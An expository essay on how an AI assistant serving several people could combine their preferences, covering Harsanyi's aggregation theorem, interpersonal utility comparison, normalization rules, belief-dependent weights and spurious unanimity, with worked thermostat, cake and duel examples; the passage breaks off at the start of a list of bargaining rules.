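### One kidney and two patients

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise that the group satisfies the expected-utility axioms. His example involves one indivisible good and two people with an equal claim to it. Segal, in *randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, uses a kidney that is worth 1 to whichever patient gets it and 0 to the other. The total is 1 whichever patient gets the kidney. If a coin decides, each patient has an expected utility of 0.5, and the total is again 1. By Harsanyi's theorem, flipping the coin is therefore no better than giving the kidney to the first patient.

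Many people think the coin flip is better, because it gives both patients a chance. But if the two direct allocations are equally good, independence implies that flipping a coin between them is exactly as good as either. More generally, *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with independence.

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that Americans accept random tax audits and calls for jury service, and accepted a draft lottery during the Vietnam War, even though these treat people equally only before the random draw. But he also notes that democratic societies usually insist on equal treatment afterwards. For example, people with identical incomes and deductions owe the same tax, and they would not accept a lottery over their tax bills.

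Harsanyi replied that a society should be at least as rational as its members. This is not very convincing, because independence is most plausible when one person bears all the consequences, and here one patient wins and the other loses. The philosopher John Broome has a better reply. He argues that the example describes the outcomes incompletely, because losing a fair draw is different from being passed over. If fair treatment is worth 0.1 to each patient, the coin flip has a total of 1.2 and is the better choice under Harsanyi's own rule.

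Something like Broome's reply seems necessary in any case. Suppose the coin favors the first patient. If the assistant still thinks a coin flip is better than handing over the kidney directly, it should flip again, and it will never hand over the kidney. To avoid this, it has to take into account that the second patient already had a chance. The drawback is that the utilities then have to include fairness, which an assistant will miss if it learns only what people think of final allocations.

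In an exact tie, the assistant can flip a coin without lowering the total. The disagreement matters in practice when the tie is not exact. If the kidney is worth 1.01 to the first patient and 1 to the second, and the utilities don't include fairness, a weighted sum with equal weights gives it to the first patient every time.

### Equal chances and unequal outcomes

People who care about equality can also reject the Pareto premise. In the fruit proof, "Together" gives both people a fruit they like or gives both coconuts, while "Apart" gives exactly one of them a coconut, whichever way the coin lands. Each person has the same chances under either gamble, so the Pareto premise requires the group to be indifferent between them. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality of well-being is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject that indifference.

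The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to the objective of an AI built for many people and defends the theorem against this worry. It argues that equality is good only because people are risk-averse, which their utility functions already reflect. This is a good argument for equal shares of money, since an extra $100 usually adds more utility for a poor person than for a rich one. The argument does not help with "Together" and "Apart", where the inequality is in utility itself.

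But an assistant that rejects the premise may choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose "Apart" gave each person a 51% chance of the better fruit instead of 50%. Ruth and Omar would both prefer it, but an assistant that cared enough about equal outcomes would still choose "Together". That choice is hard to justify to the only two people affected. Unanimity is a weaker guide when people agree only because they have different beliefs about the facts, and in that case the theorem no longer holds.

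An assistant trained on data will probably violate the Pareto premise slightly, even if its designer accepts the premise. Nascimento shows, in a paper first circulated in 2025, that a slight violation still leaves the assistant's utility close to a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. Suppose that whenever everyone finds X at least as good as Y, the assistant's utility for X is at most ε below its utility for Y. Then some weighted sum, with nonnegative weights and an added constant, is within ε/2 of the assistant's utility for every gamble. The converse also holds.

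An example adapted from the paper has three options for a meeting: Monday, Tuesday in one room, and Tuesday in a second room. Ruth's utilities for these options are 1, 0 and 0, and Omar's are 0, 1 and 1, so neither has a preference between the rooms. The assistant slightly prefers the second room, and its utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1. Here ε is 0.1. A weight of 0.9 on Omar's utility and 0 on Ruth's, plus a constant of 0.05, gives 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, each of which differs from the assistant's utility by 0.05.

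Nascimento's bound implies that when such an assistant picks its favorite option, the weighted sum is at most ε below its best available value. This guarantee is useful only if ε is small compared with the range of the assistant's utilities. If the assistant assigned 0, 0 and 1 to the three options, ε would be as large as that range, and any ranking would count as "approximately" a weighted sum.

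### Utility and welfare

Amartya Sen objected that even if all the premises are true, the theorem yields "only linearity", not utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but the utilities in the theorem describe how people rank gambles. Harsanyi did not show that these utilities also measure how well off people are.

Suppose we could measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 100. Ruth and Omar are both cautious, so their utilities are the square roots of their welfare. One policy gives Ruth 100 and Omar 0, and another gives each of them 36. The first policy has higher total welfare (100 against 72), but the second has higher total utility (12 against 10). An assistant that follows Harsanyi with equal weights will choose the second policy, and a classical utilitarian will choose the first.

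Weymark added that the weighted sum depends on how we choose to represent preferences as numbers. If we square all of Ruth's utilities and use a more complicated formula to evaluate gambles, the new numbers represent her preferences just as well. The group's utility is then no longer a weighted sum of the individual numbers, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Harsanyi replied, in a passage Greaves quotes, that Sen would have us maximize a sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and he called this a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway. Before decision theory, she argues, nobody had settled what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Similarly, ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a cube that is "twice as big" has twice the side length, face area or volume. On her view, Harsanyi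 gave a vague term a precise meaning, and there is no further fact about whether utility "really" is welfare. Her argument raises the question of what the 100 and the 36 in the example above are supposed to measure.

Fleurbaey and Mongin instead assume that welfare is a definite quantity. They consider a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and suppose that this ranking can be extended to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. The theorem then implies that the ranking also follows a weighted sum of utilities. If the possible outcomes are varied enough, the two sums can rank them all the same way only if each person's welfare equals her utility, except for the choice of zero and unit. The square-root example violates this condition, so a utilitarian who insists on the first policy there must give up one of the premises. Greaves objects that the proof assumes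 welfare has a definite meaning independent of preferences over gambles, which she denies.

The dispute is unresolved. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that a reply by Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it vindicated Harsanyi. The issue is narrower for someone designing an assistant. Choices among gambles can reveal utilities in Harsanyi's sense, and the theorem applies to those whatever we call them. A designer who wants to maximize welfare in some other sense needs another way to measure it.

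### A form without the weights

For a designer who accepts the premises, the theorem reduces the choice of W to one number per principal. But as Peitler and Schlag point out, Harsanyi did not identify these numbers, and identifying them requires additional axioms.

The choice of weights can determine which option the assistant picks. In the original thermostat example, with weights that add up to 1, the assistant picks A if Ruth's weight is above two thirds, C if it is below one third, and B in between. An assistant with any of these weights satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Strong Pareto rules out a weight of zero for Omar, but it allows a weight of one in a million.

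Making the weights equal does not solve the problem by itself. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so any set of positive weights can be made equal by rescaling the utilities. For this reason, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

The theorem also takes everyone's preferences as given. It doesn't restrict how Omar's weight should change if he wanted something else. An assistant still learning what its principals want has to consider many possible sets of preferences, and its designer needs to choose weights for each.

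## Comparing one person's gain with another's

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the designer to choose one weight per principal, and the principals' preferences don't supply it. In the original thermostat example, B has the highest total. If we triple Omar's utilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, he still ranks every gamble as before, but the totals change:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
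| Omar, tripled | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Total | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The highest total has moved from B to C, as it does whenever we multiply Omar's utilities by more than 2. If we multiply them by less than one half, A has the highest total. To choose, the assistant needs what economists call an interpersonal comparison of utility.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing differences in utility from comparing levels of utility. Ranking options by the sum of utilities requires comparing only differences. If we add 1 to all of Ruth's utilities, every total rises by 1 and B still has the highest. The egalitarian rule requires comparing levels. After the same addition, Omar is worse off than Ruth at every setting, so the rule now picks C.

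### What choices cannot reveal

An assistant can use people's mistakes to measure the intensity of their preferences only if it knows how consistently each person chooses, which is *k* in the model of noisy choice. Omar's choice frequencies are the same whether he has utilities of (0, 0.4, 0.6) and a *k* of 5, or utilities of (0, 1.2, 1.8) and a *k* of 5/3, yet B is best overall in the first case and C in the second. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that a careful player with little at stake looks just like an erratic player with a lot at stake. Pitis (2026) writes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choice data identify only the product of scale and consistency.

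Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates how much weight a user puts on each of several reward functions, and requires the weights to add up to 1. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates one reward function and each rater's reliability, and repeatedly rescales the rewards to a standard size. Such conventions are harmless when there is one reward function to learn, since rescaling it never changes which option is best, but with several principals the convention determines whose gains count for more.

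Assuming that everyone is equally consistent is also a convention, and it is risky. Suppose Omar has his original utilities but is often distracted, so that his *k* is 5/3, while the assistant assumes 5 for both people. It will infer that his utilities are only (0, 0.13, 0.2). The totals become 0.6 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.2 for C, so the assistant chooses A over the compromise, B, because Omar's distraction made his preferences look weaker than they are.

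### Looking for a common unit

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating a person's consistency requires a calibration reward function, one whose values we already know. To compare two people, we would need something we know is worth the same to both.

Measuring gains in money gives more weight to people who can pay more. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist that sells to students and adults. If it can charge separate prices, students pay $20 and adults $35; otherwise everyone pays $30. The single price raises total consumer surplus (what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid) from $71,250 to $82,500. But the students' surplus falls from 25% to about 6% of the most they could get, while the adults' rises from 25% to about 33%. If the two groups are the same size, adding these percentages favors separate prices.

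Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define a common unit more generally. They call two people's utilities comparable if some kind of change to the outcome always adds the same amount to both. For people who satisfy the expected-utility axioms, the change can be a shift in probabilities that everyone welcomes. For example, Ruth and Omar would both rather have B than an even chance of A or C. If we declare the move from that gamble to B equally valuable to both, their original utilities get equal weight and B wins.

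However, Ruth and Omar would also both rather have B than a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. On the original scales, getting B instead of that gamble is worth 0.04 to Ruth and 0.16 to Omar. If we treat *these* gains as equal, Ruth's utilities count four times as much as Omar's, and A wins. Caradonna and Raines accept that several units can be valid and that choosing among them requires further economic or ethical considerations. They show that Harsanyi's weighted sums, range normalization (below) and even Nash's rule all add up utilities in some common unit, and differ only in the unit.

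### Three ways to fix the scale

A normalization method sets the unit by making some statistic of everyone's utilities equal. The simplest method makes each person's utilities add up to 1, as Fickinger and colleagues assumed in their bandit model. This doesn't fix the scale, because the zero point of a utility function is also arbitrary. Utilities of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) add up to 1 and represent the same preferences as Ruth's (0.6, 0.4, 0), but the differences between options are a quarter as large. With those numbers for Ruth, C would win. The rule must also set everyone's worst option to 0, which makes everyone's average gain over their worst option equal.

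Range normalization sets the utility of each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, so it treats the gap between best and worst as equal for everyone. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule of summing these utilities from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions.

Variance normalization rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean). Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, mainly for someone unsure which moral theory is right, a problem with the same mathematics. They want each theory, or person, to have "equal say", and argue that the other two rules don't provide it.

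One objection to the sum-to-one rule is that it treats mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one person likes three of four options equally and hates the fourth, while another loves one option and is indifferent among the rest. The rule gives the first person utilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and the second (1, 0, 0, 0), so the second person's strong feeling counts three times as much. Range normalization treats these two people alike, but it favors people who sort options into two groups. Someone who rates half the options 1 and the other half 0 has a lot at stake in most choices between two options. Someone who rates one option 1, one option 0 and everything else 0.5 usually has nothing at stake, and range normalization does not correct for this difference.

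The positive argument for variance is less decisive. A person whose utilities are all equal has no influence on the outcome, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a person's "say" by the distance from such a flat utility function. With straight-line distance, equal say means equal variance. If distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument leads to range normalization. They prefer variance partly because a second argument, based on how much a voter can expect to gain from a little extra voting power, also supports it.

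### Options that nobody chooses

All three rules pick B from the original menu, but adding options can change the result. In one case, the thermostat gains two more cool settings that nobody can tell apart from A. In another, it instead gains a very hot setting, D, which is worth −0.9 to Ruth and 0 to Omar on the original scales. D is therefore the worst setting for Ruth and ties with A as the worst for Omar.

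| Rule | What it makes equal | A, B, C | With two copies of A | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to one | average gain over the worst option | B | C | C |
| Range | gap between best and worst | B | B | C |
| Variance | spread around the average | B | B | C |

The copies hurt Ruth under the sum-to-one rule because she now has to spread her total of 1 over three settings she loves. Her utility for B falls to 0.18, which brings the total for B to 0.58, just below C's total of 0.6.

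D hurts Ruth under every rule. With range normalization, her loss from moving from B to C used to be 0.67, but D has stretched her scale, so the loss is now only 0.27. Omar's gain is still 0.33, which now exceeds her loss, so Ruth gets a warmer room because she hates the hot one, even though nobody was going to choose it.

Peitler and Schlag show that, under range normalization, adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others if each person finds it no better than their best existing option and no worse than their worst. Some sensitivity to other options is unavoidable if comparisons between people rest only on preferences because, as Dhillon and Mertens argue, we can tell how strongly someone prefers A to B only by looking at how they compare both with something else. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no normalization that yields Pareto-optimal choices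 without a dictator is independent of irrelevant alternatives.

A designer can choose which options to normalize over, such as those on the current menu. If the menu has only two options, all three rules give everyone with a preference the same gap between them, so the sum becomes a majority vote. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from David Pearce about five children. Under the first policy, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a curable illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Normalizing over these two policies makes the first win by four to one.

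Majority votes can also produce cycles. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every normalization over the current menu produces such cycles.

The alternative is to normalize over everything that could come up. In the children's example, that includes policies under which one of the other four dies, and compared with death an extra toy is worth almost nothing. This seems clearly better in principle, but someone has to list the possible options and, for variance, say how likely each is to arise, and those choices affect the weights. Current methods often normalize over only the options at hand, which is easier. *DARC* (2026), which combines several reward models (programs that score a chatbot's answers), divides each model's scores by their standard deviation over the candidate answers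 to one prompt. A model that scores all the answers about equally thus gets as much influence as one that gives some of them very low scores.

### Exaggeration after normalization

Each rule blocks the simplest kind of exaggeration. If Omar triples all the utilities he reports, normalization divides them by three. But people can still misstate the relative sizes of their utilities.

Under the sum-to-one rule, Ruth can claim that A is worth 1 and everything else 0, the same exaggeration that won her A in the first example. Under range normalization, this claim would backfire. A and C would tie at 1, ahead of B at 0.67, and a coin toss between A and C is worth 0.3 to Ruth on her original scale, less than the 0.4 she gets from B. Once D is an option, she gains by hiding how much she hates it. If she says that D is no worse than C, her scale shrinks back to what it was and B wins again, but the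 assistant then has no information that it must never pick D.

Under variance normalization, Ruth would get C, her worst setting, if she put everything on A. But a person can gain by overstating how much they like a compromise. Suppose Ruth's true utilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and Omar's are as before. Scaling each person's utilities to a standard deviation of 1 gives totals of 2.23 for A, 1.85 for B and 2.41 for C, so C is chosen. If Ruth instead claims (0.6, 0.4, 0), the total for B rises to 3.21, and she gets B, which is worth 0.1 to her, instead of C, which is worth 0.

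### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose by making them. If Omar's utilities really were a thousand times larger than Ruth's, an assistant that maximized their total utility would give him his way in almost every decision they shared.

Normalization prevents this, since no one's scale can be larger than anyone else's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the monster to explain that someone might believe people's feelings differ in strength and still rescale utilities, because it seems unfair for one individual to have that much influence.

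But the same rescaling removes differences that most people would want to count. Suppose Omar has a circulation disorder that makes cold rooms painful, so he has three times as much at stake as Ruth. The true total now favors C, but the normalized total still favors B. Normalizing over all possible decisions helps somewhat, because Omar can then have more at stake than Ruth in heating if he has less at stake elsewhere. It doesn't help someone whose illness raises the stakes of every decision.

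An assistant that learns only from choices can't distinguish a monster from a patient or an ordinary person, because all three may make the same choices. It would need other evidence, such as a diagnosis or what Omar says about the pain. But if it gives more weight to people who report intense feelings, everyone has a reason to claim to have them.

### Fact, stipulation or nonsense

Harsanyi thought that comparisons of different people's utility are factual judgments. For example, when you give away a spare concert ticket, you try to work out which friend would enjoy the concert most. He suggested that a single function, reflecting the laws of psychology, relates anyone's circumstances and personal characteristics to their utility. We know this function only roughly, so we will make errors, especially about people from other cultures, but these errors don't make the comparisons meaningless.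 He admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art enjoy it or deceive themselves.

Harsanyi's account describes well how people compare gains in daily life. It doesn't fully answer the skeptic, because laws that perfectly predict everyone's choices would predict them just as well if we tripled the utilities of everyone with Omar's characteristics. To answer the skeptic, Harsanyi needs psychology to measure something beyond choice, such as the strength of a feeling.

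The economist Lionel Robbins denied in 1932 that anyone could compare one person's gain with another's, since introspection gives no access to another mind. Manski quotes Arrow as writing in 1951 that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, but notes that by 1978 Arrow was willing to adopt the utilitarian viewpoint for the sake of a paper. Someone who rejects all comparisons can still use the Pareto condition, but it doesn't settle the choice among A, B and C. The assistant still has to choose a thermostat setting, and if it picks B, it acts as if Omar's scale were between half and twice the size of Ruth's.

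A third view is that the weights express an ethical decision about how much each person's interests should count. Manski cites a remark by Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet that this is probably the dominant view among theorists of optimal taxation, who treat utilities as "normative constructs". On this view, range or variance normalization should be judged by whether it is fair and needs no psychological support. This view fits the designer's position best, since choice data will never determine the weights. It also makes the designer, or whoever instructs the designer, responsible for them.

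Rough comparisons may be enough to choose an option. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models comparisons that are possible in some cases but not others, and finds that even very weak assumptions can narrow the choice to relatively few options. In the original thermostat example, a designer who is confident only that Omar's scale is between 0.6 and 1.8 times Ruth's can choose B. If Ruth's utilities for A, B and C were instead (0.9, 0.1, 0) and Omar's were (0, 0.1, 0.9), the same range would not settle the choice between A and C, because A is best for every factor below 1 and C for every factor above it.

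## When the humans disagree about the facts

So far, Ruth and Omar have wanted different temperatures but agreed on what each thermostat setting would do. Harsanyi's theorem requires this agreement because it concerns gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts. In practice, people who share an assistant also disagree about what will happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that when they do, an assistant with a fixed weight for each principal may choose a policy that every principal considers worse than another available one.

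### A bet on a cake

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon see a cake and decide who gets it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. They have to choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

If the robot always splits the cake equally, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it to an equal split.

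A robot with fixed weights can't give them this result. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. The robot decides after it has seen the cake, so it compares these sums:

| | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Alice gets the whole cake | 30*r* |
| They split it | 20*r* + 20(1 − *r*) = 20 |
| Bob gets the whole cake | 30(1 − *r*) |

Whatever the cake's color, the robot gives Alice everything if *r* is above two thirds, gives Bob everything if it is below one third, and splits the cake if it is in between. When *r* is exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the robot could choose between them by color, but either Alice or Bob would still never get more than half the cake. So no fixed weights give both people an expected utility of 27.

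### How the weights change

The supporting-line argument still works if we calculate each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes $w_A \mathbb{E}_A[U_A] + w_B \mathbb{E}_B[U_B]$ for some starting weights, where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is an average that uses Alice's probabilities and $\mathbb{E}_B$ one that uses Bob's. Alice's expected utility has one part for each color:

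$$\mathbb{E}_A[U_A] = P_A(\text{red})\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A \mid \text{red}] + P_A(\text{green})\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A \mid \text{green}]$$

Bob's has the same form. What the robot does with a red cake affects only the red parts, so when it sees red it should maximize

$$w_A P_A(\text{red})\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A \mid \text{red}] + w_B P_B(\text{red})\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B \mid \text{red}]$$

This is again a weighted sum, but each person's weight is now multiplied by the probability they gave to red. If both weights start at 0.5, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. After green, Alice's and Bob's numbers are swapped.

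Critch and Russell prove the same for any number of steps and principals. Write $h_t$ for everything the assistant has observed and done by step *t*, and $P_j(h_t)$ for the probability that principal *j* gave in advance to those observations, given the assistant's actions. Every Pareto-optimal policy has some starting weights $w_j$ such that, at each step, it chooses the action *a* that maximizes

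$$\sum_j w_j \, P_j(h_t) \, \mathbb{E}_j[U_j \mid h_t, a]$$

The assistant thus judges how well an action serves Omar by Omar's own beliefs. If Omar is convinced that a herbal tea will cure his cold, the assistant treats the tea as a likely cure when it considers his interests, even if Ruth thinks it is useless. The weights also shift toward whoever predicted the observations better. If everyone has the same beliefs, the factor $P_j(h_t)$ is the same for everyone and doesn't affect the choice, so the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

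The robot bets only when the disagreement is large enough to make a bet worthwhile. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their color, their weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would split the cake. Both would prefer this, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each. With the original beliefs, the robot carries out the bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

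The weights follow the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a hypothesis's probability on evidence. The assistant behaves as if either Alice or Bob were right about both the facts and the values, and as if it were gradually learning which of them was. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) calls this correlation between facts and values a fiction. He adds that a person who reasoned this way might feel she was discovering the answer to a moral question.

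Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a small grid. Principal 1 wanted the robot to reach one goal and believed every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another goal and believed the ground was icy, so that 20% of moves would fail. In the first run there was no ice. The robot set out toward principal 2's goal, but turned toward principal 1's after eight successful moves in a row, which principal 2 had given a probability of only about 17%. In the second run the ground was icy and the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero permanently. These runs, which involved no real people, show that the program follows the theorem.

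### Knowing, committing and staying out

Critch and Russell make the strong assumption that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't revise their own. If Alice hears that Bob is 90% sure of green, she might suspect that he has already seen the cake. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Alice and Bob must therefore have started from different probabilities. If their disagreement comes from private information instead, Critch suggests that Alice might offer Bob some of her weight in exchange for what he knows, but he leaves open how such a trade would work.

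The robot also has to find out what the principals believe, and they may gain by misleading it. Suppose Alice says she is only 50% sure of red. With equal starting weights, a red cake still raises her weight to 0.83, so she gets all of it. But a green cake now lowers her weight only to 0.36, which is above one third, so the robot splits it. By her true beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than if they had never bet. Critch lists the incentive to misreport beliefs among the problems his framework doesn't solve.

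Another assumption is that the principals choose the policy in advance and stick to it. Once Bob sees a red cake, he knows he will get nothing and wants to renegotiate, but Alice has no reason to agree. For their first run, Desai and colleagues estimated what principal 2 could expect to receive at each point on the robot's path by running 100 simulations from that point. The estimate began to fall sharply when the robot turned toward the other goal. They note that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

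Finally, in Critch and Russell's model, only the assistant acts after the principals have chosen its policy. In a multi-principal assistance game, the humans act in every round. Alice could therefore put a red lamp over the cake to influence the robot, whose decision depends on the color it sees. Critch and Russell leave the case where principals continue to act for future work.

### Spurious unanimity

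Alice and Bob both want the bet, but they cannot both be right about the cake. If their utilities are comparable, an outsider can see that the bet lowers the total. Whatever the cake's color, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while an equal split would give them 40 between them.

People sometimes prefer the same option for reasons that contradict each other, which the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015), he imagines a poor country that could get a bridge to its rich, modern neighbor. Some citizens dislike the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to sweep it away. The others treasure it and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without changing much. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this gives an outside funder no reason to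 build it. In his view, only the citizens' grounds for their preference could give someone else a reason to act, and these grounds conflict. He doesn't conclude that the funder should refuse.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen considering a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 to each of them, so both prefer to fight. But no single belief about the winner could justify both preferences, because the duel is worth fighting only for a man whose chance of winning is above five sixths, and they can't both have a chance that high.

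This suggests a test for separating bets from other agreements. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) accept that one option is better for a group only if everyone involved prefers it and would all still prefer it under some single shared belief. The cake bet fails because Alice gains over an equal split only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. Other deals can pass even when the people making them disagree. In one example, an inventor is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is only 30% but puts up the $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. He would gain at any probability above one sixth, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

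The search for a shared belief uses only people's utilities, so nobody can influence that part of the test by misreporting a belief. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) use the parties' actual beliefs instead, and call an allocation inefficient if it is inefficient under every mixture of them. The cake bet is inefficient by this test too. For example, at a 90% chance of red, the bet gives Alice 27 and Bob 3 on average. A lottery that gives Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and otherwise splits it would give her 27 and him 6.

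### One belief for the whole group

Combining everyone's beliefs into one set of group beliefs, combining their values into one set of group values, and then maximizing expected utility does not work in general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that if such a method respects unanimous beliefs and always leads to Pareto-optimal decisions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member, a dictator.

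The duel shows why. Both men prefer to fight, so the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too. But with equal weights, the duel has a total utility of −4 no matter who wins, so the group will reject it. The group will favor the duel only if it gives one man more than five sixths of the weight and is more than five sixths sure that he will win.

Critch and Russell avoid this result by giving up the separation between beliefs and values. Their assistant has no group belief and pairs each principal's utilities with that principal's own probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues (2004) instead weaken the Pareto condition, applying it only to options for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its belief is a weighted average of their beliefs. With equal weights, such a group would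 consider red and green equally likely and split the cake. It would also consider each gentleman equally likely to win the duel, and reject it.

But people may agree on a probability for bad reasons too. Mongin describes an urn that contains mostly black balls. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and both balls are white. If we ask whether the number of white balls drawn is even, each will say it probably isn't, because each assumes the other drew black. Someone who hears both answers can infer that both balls were white, so the number is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that even the weakened Pareto condition respects this kind of mistaken agreement. An assistant that hears from several people should therefore ask what each of them has seen before it averages their probabilities.

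The conflict with the full Pareto condition remains even when people's beliefs differ only slightly. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who consider many probabilities possible but find some more plausible than others. If their tastes differ enough, a planner who follows the Pareto condition has to ignore somebody unless there is one set of probabilities that everyone finds most plausible.

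People with identical beliefs can also agree spuriously if those beliefs are imprecise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians both think the probability of some event is between 20% and 80%. A reform would give the first politician a utility of 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the second the reverse. Neither judges the status quo, worth 0 to both, to be at least as good as the reform, because the reform's expected utility is 10 for the first politician if the probability is 80%, and 10 for the second if it is 20%. Yet the reform would lower their total utility by 40 whether or not the event happens.

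### Losing influence by predicting badly

Critch defends shifting weights on the grounds that without them, the principals would pass up a policy that they all prefer at the time they negotiate. He worries about companies or countries that could each build a separate AI system and compete. They are more likely to share one if it looks attractive to all of them. This is a good defense when the parties can walk away, since they will use their own beliefs to decide whether to sign. It is much weaker when a designer chooses the objective of a household assistant, because the designer doesn't need to win over Alice and Bob with a bet that is sure to lower their total.

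Small errors can also shift the weights a lot. Suppose it rains on 70% of days. Ruth puts the chance of rain at 70% every day, Omar puts it at 60%, and the assistant sees the weather. If they start with equal weights, Omar's weight will be about 10% after 100 days and about 0.04% after a year. Ruth will control the thermostat almost completely, even though Omar's forecasts have nothing to do with how much he minds the cold.

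Economists have found the same pattern in markets. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto-optimal allocation in their model, only people's beliefs and patience determine whose consumption eventually vanishes. Other things being equal, those who learn from evidence and haven't ruled out the truth survive. These results may not hold when people cannot trade on every possible event.

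Omar would be much safer if he were less certain. Suppose he initially gave a 10% probability to Ruth's theory that it rains on 70% of days, and updated his beliefs as the days went by. He would give any sequence of wet and dry days at least a tenth of the probability Ruth gave it. If he and Ruth started with equal weights, his weight could never fall below one eleventh.

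## Bargaining solutions and protection for the worst-off

Since 1950, economists have studied what makes a bargain fair when people share something but want different things. Some of their answers let a designer choose W without first deciding how Ruth's units of utility compare with Omar's. A different approach is to do as well as possible for whoever ends up worst off.

### Four objectives

Suppose Ruth and Omar can share an assistant that runs their home under policy X, Y or Z. If they can't agree on a policy, they get no assistant, which is worth 0 to each. The payoffs the principals get without an agreement are called the disagreement point, which here is (0, 0).

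| | Ruth | Omar | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Z | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | 4.5 |

In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) defines four rules for such problems. Here $x_i$ is what person *i* gets from a policy and $d_i$ is what she gets from disagreement.

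- The sum rule maximizes $x_1 + \dots + x_N$.
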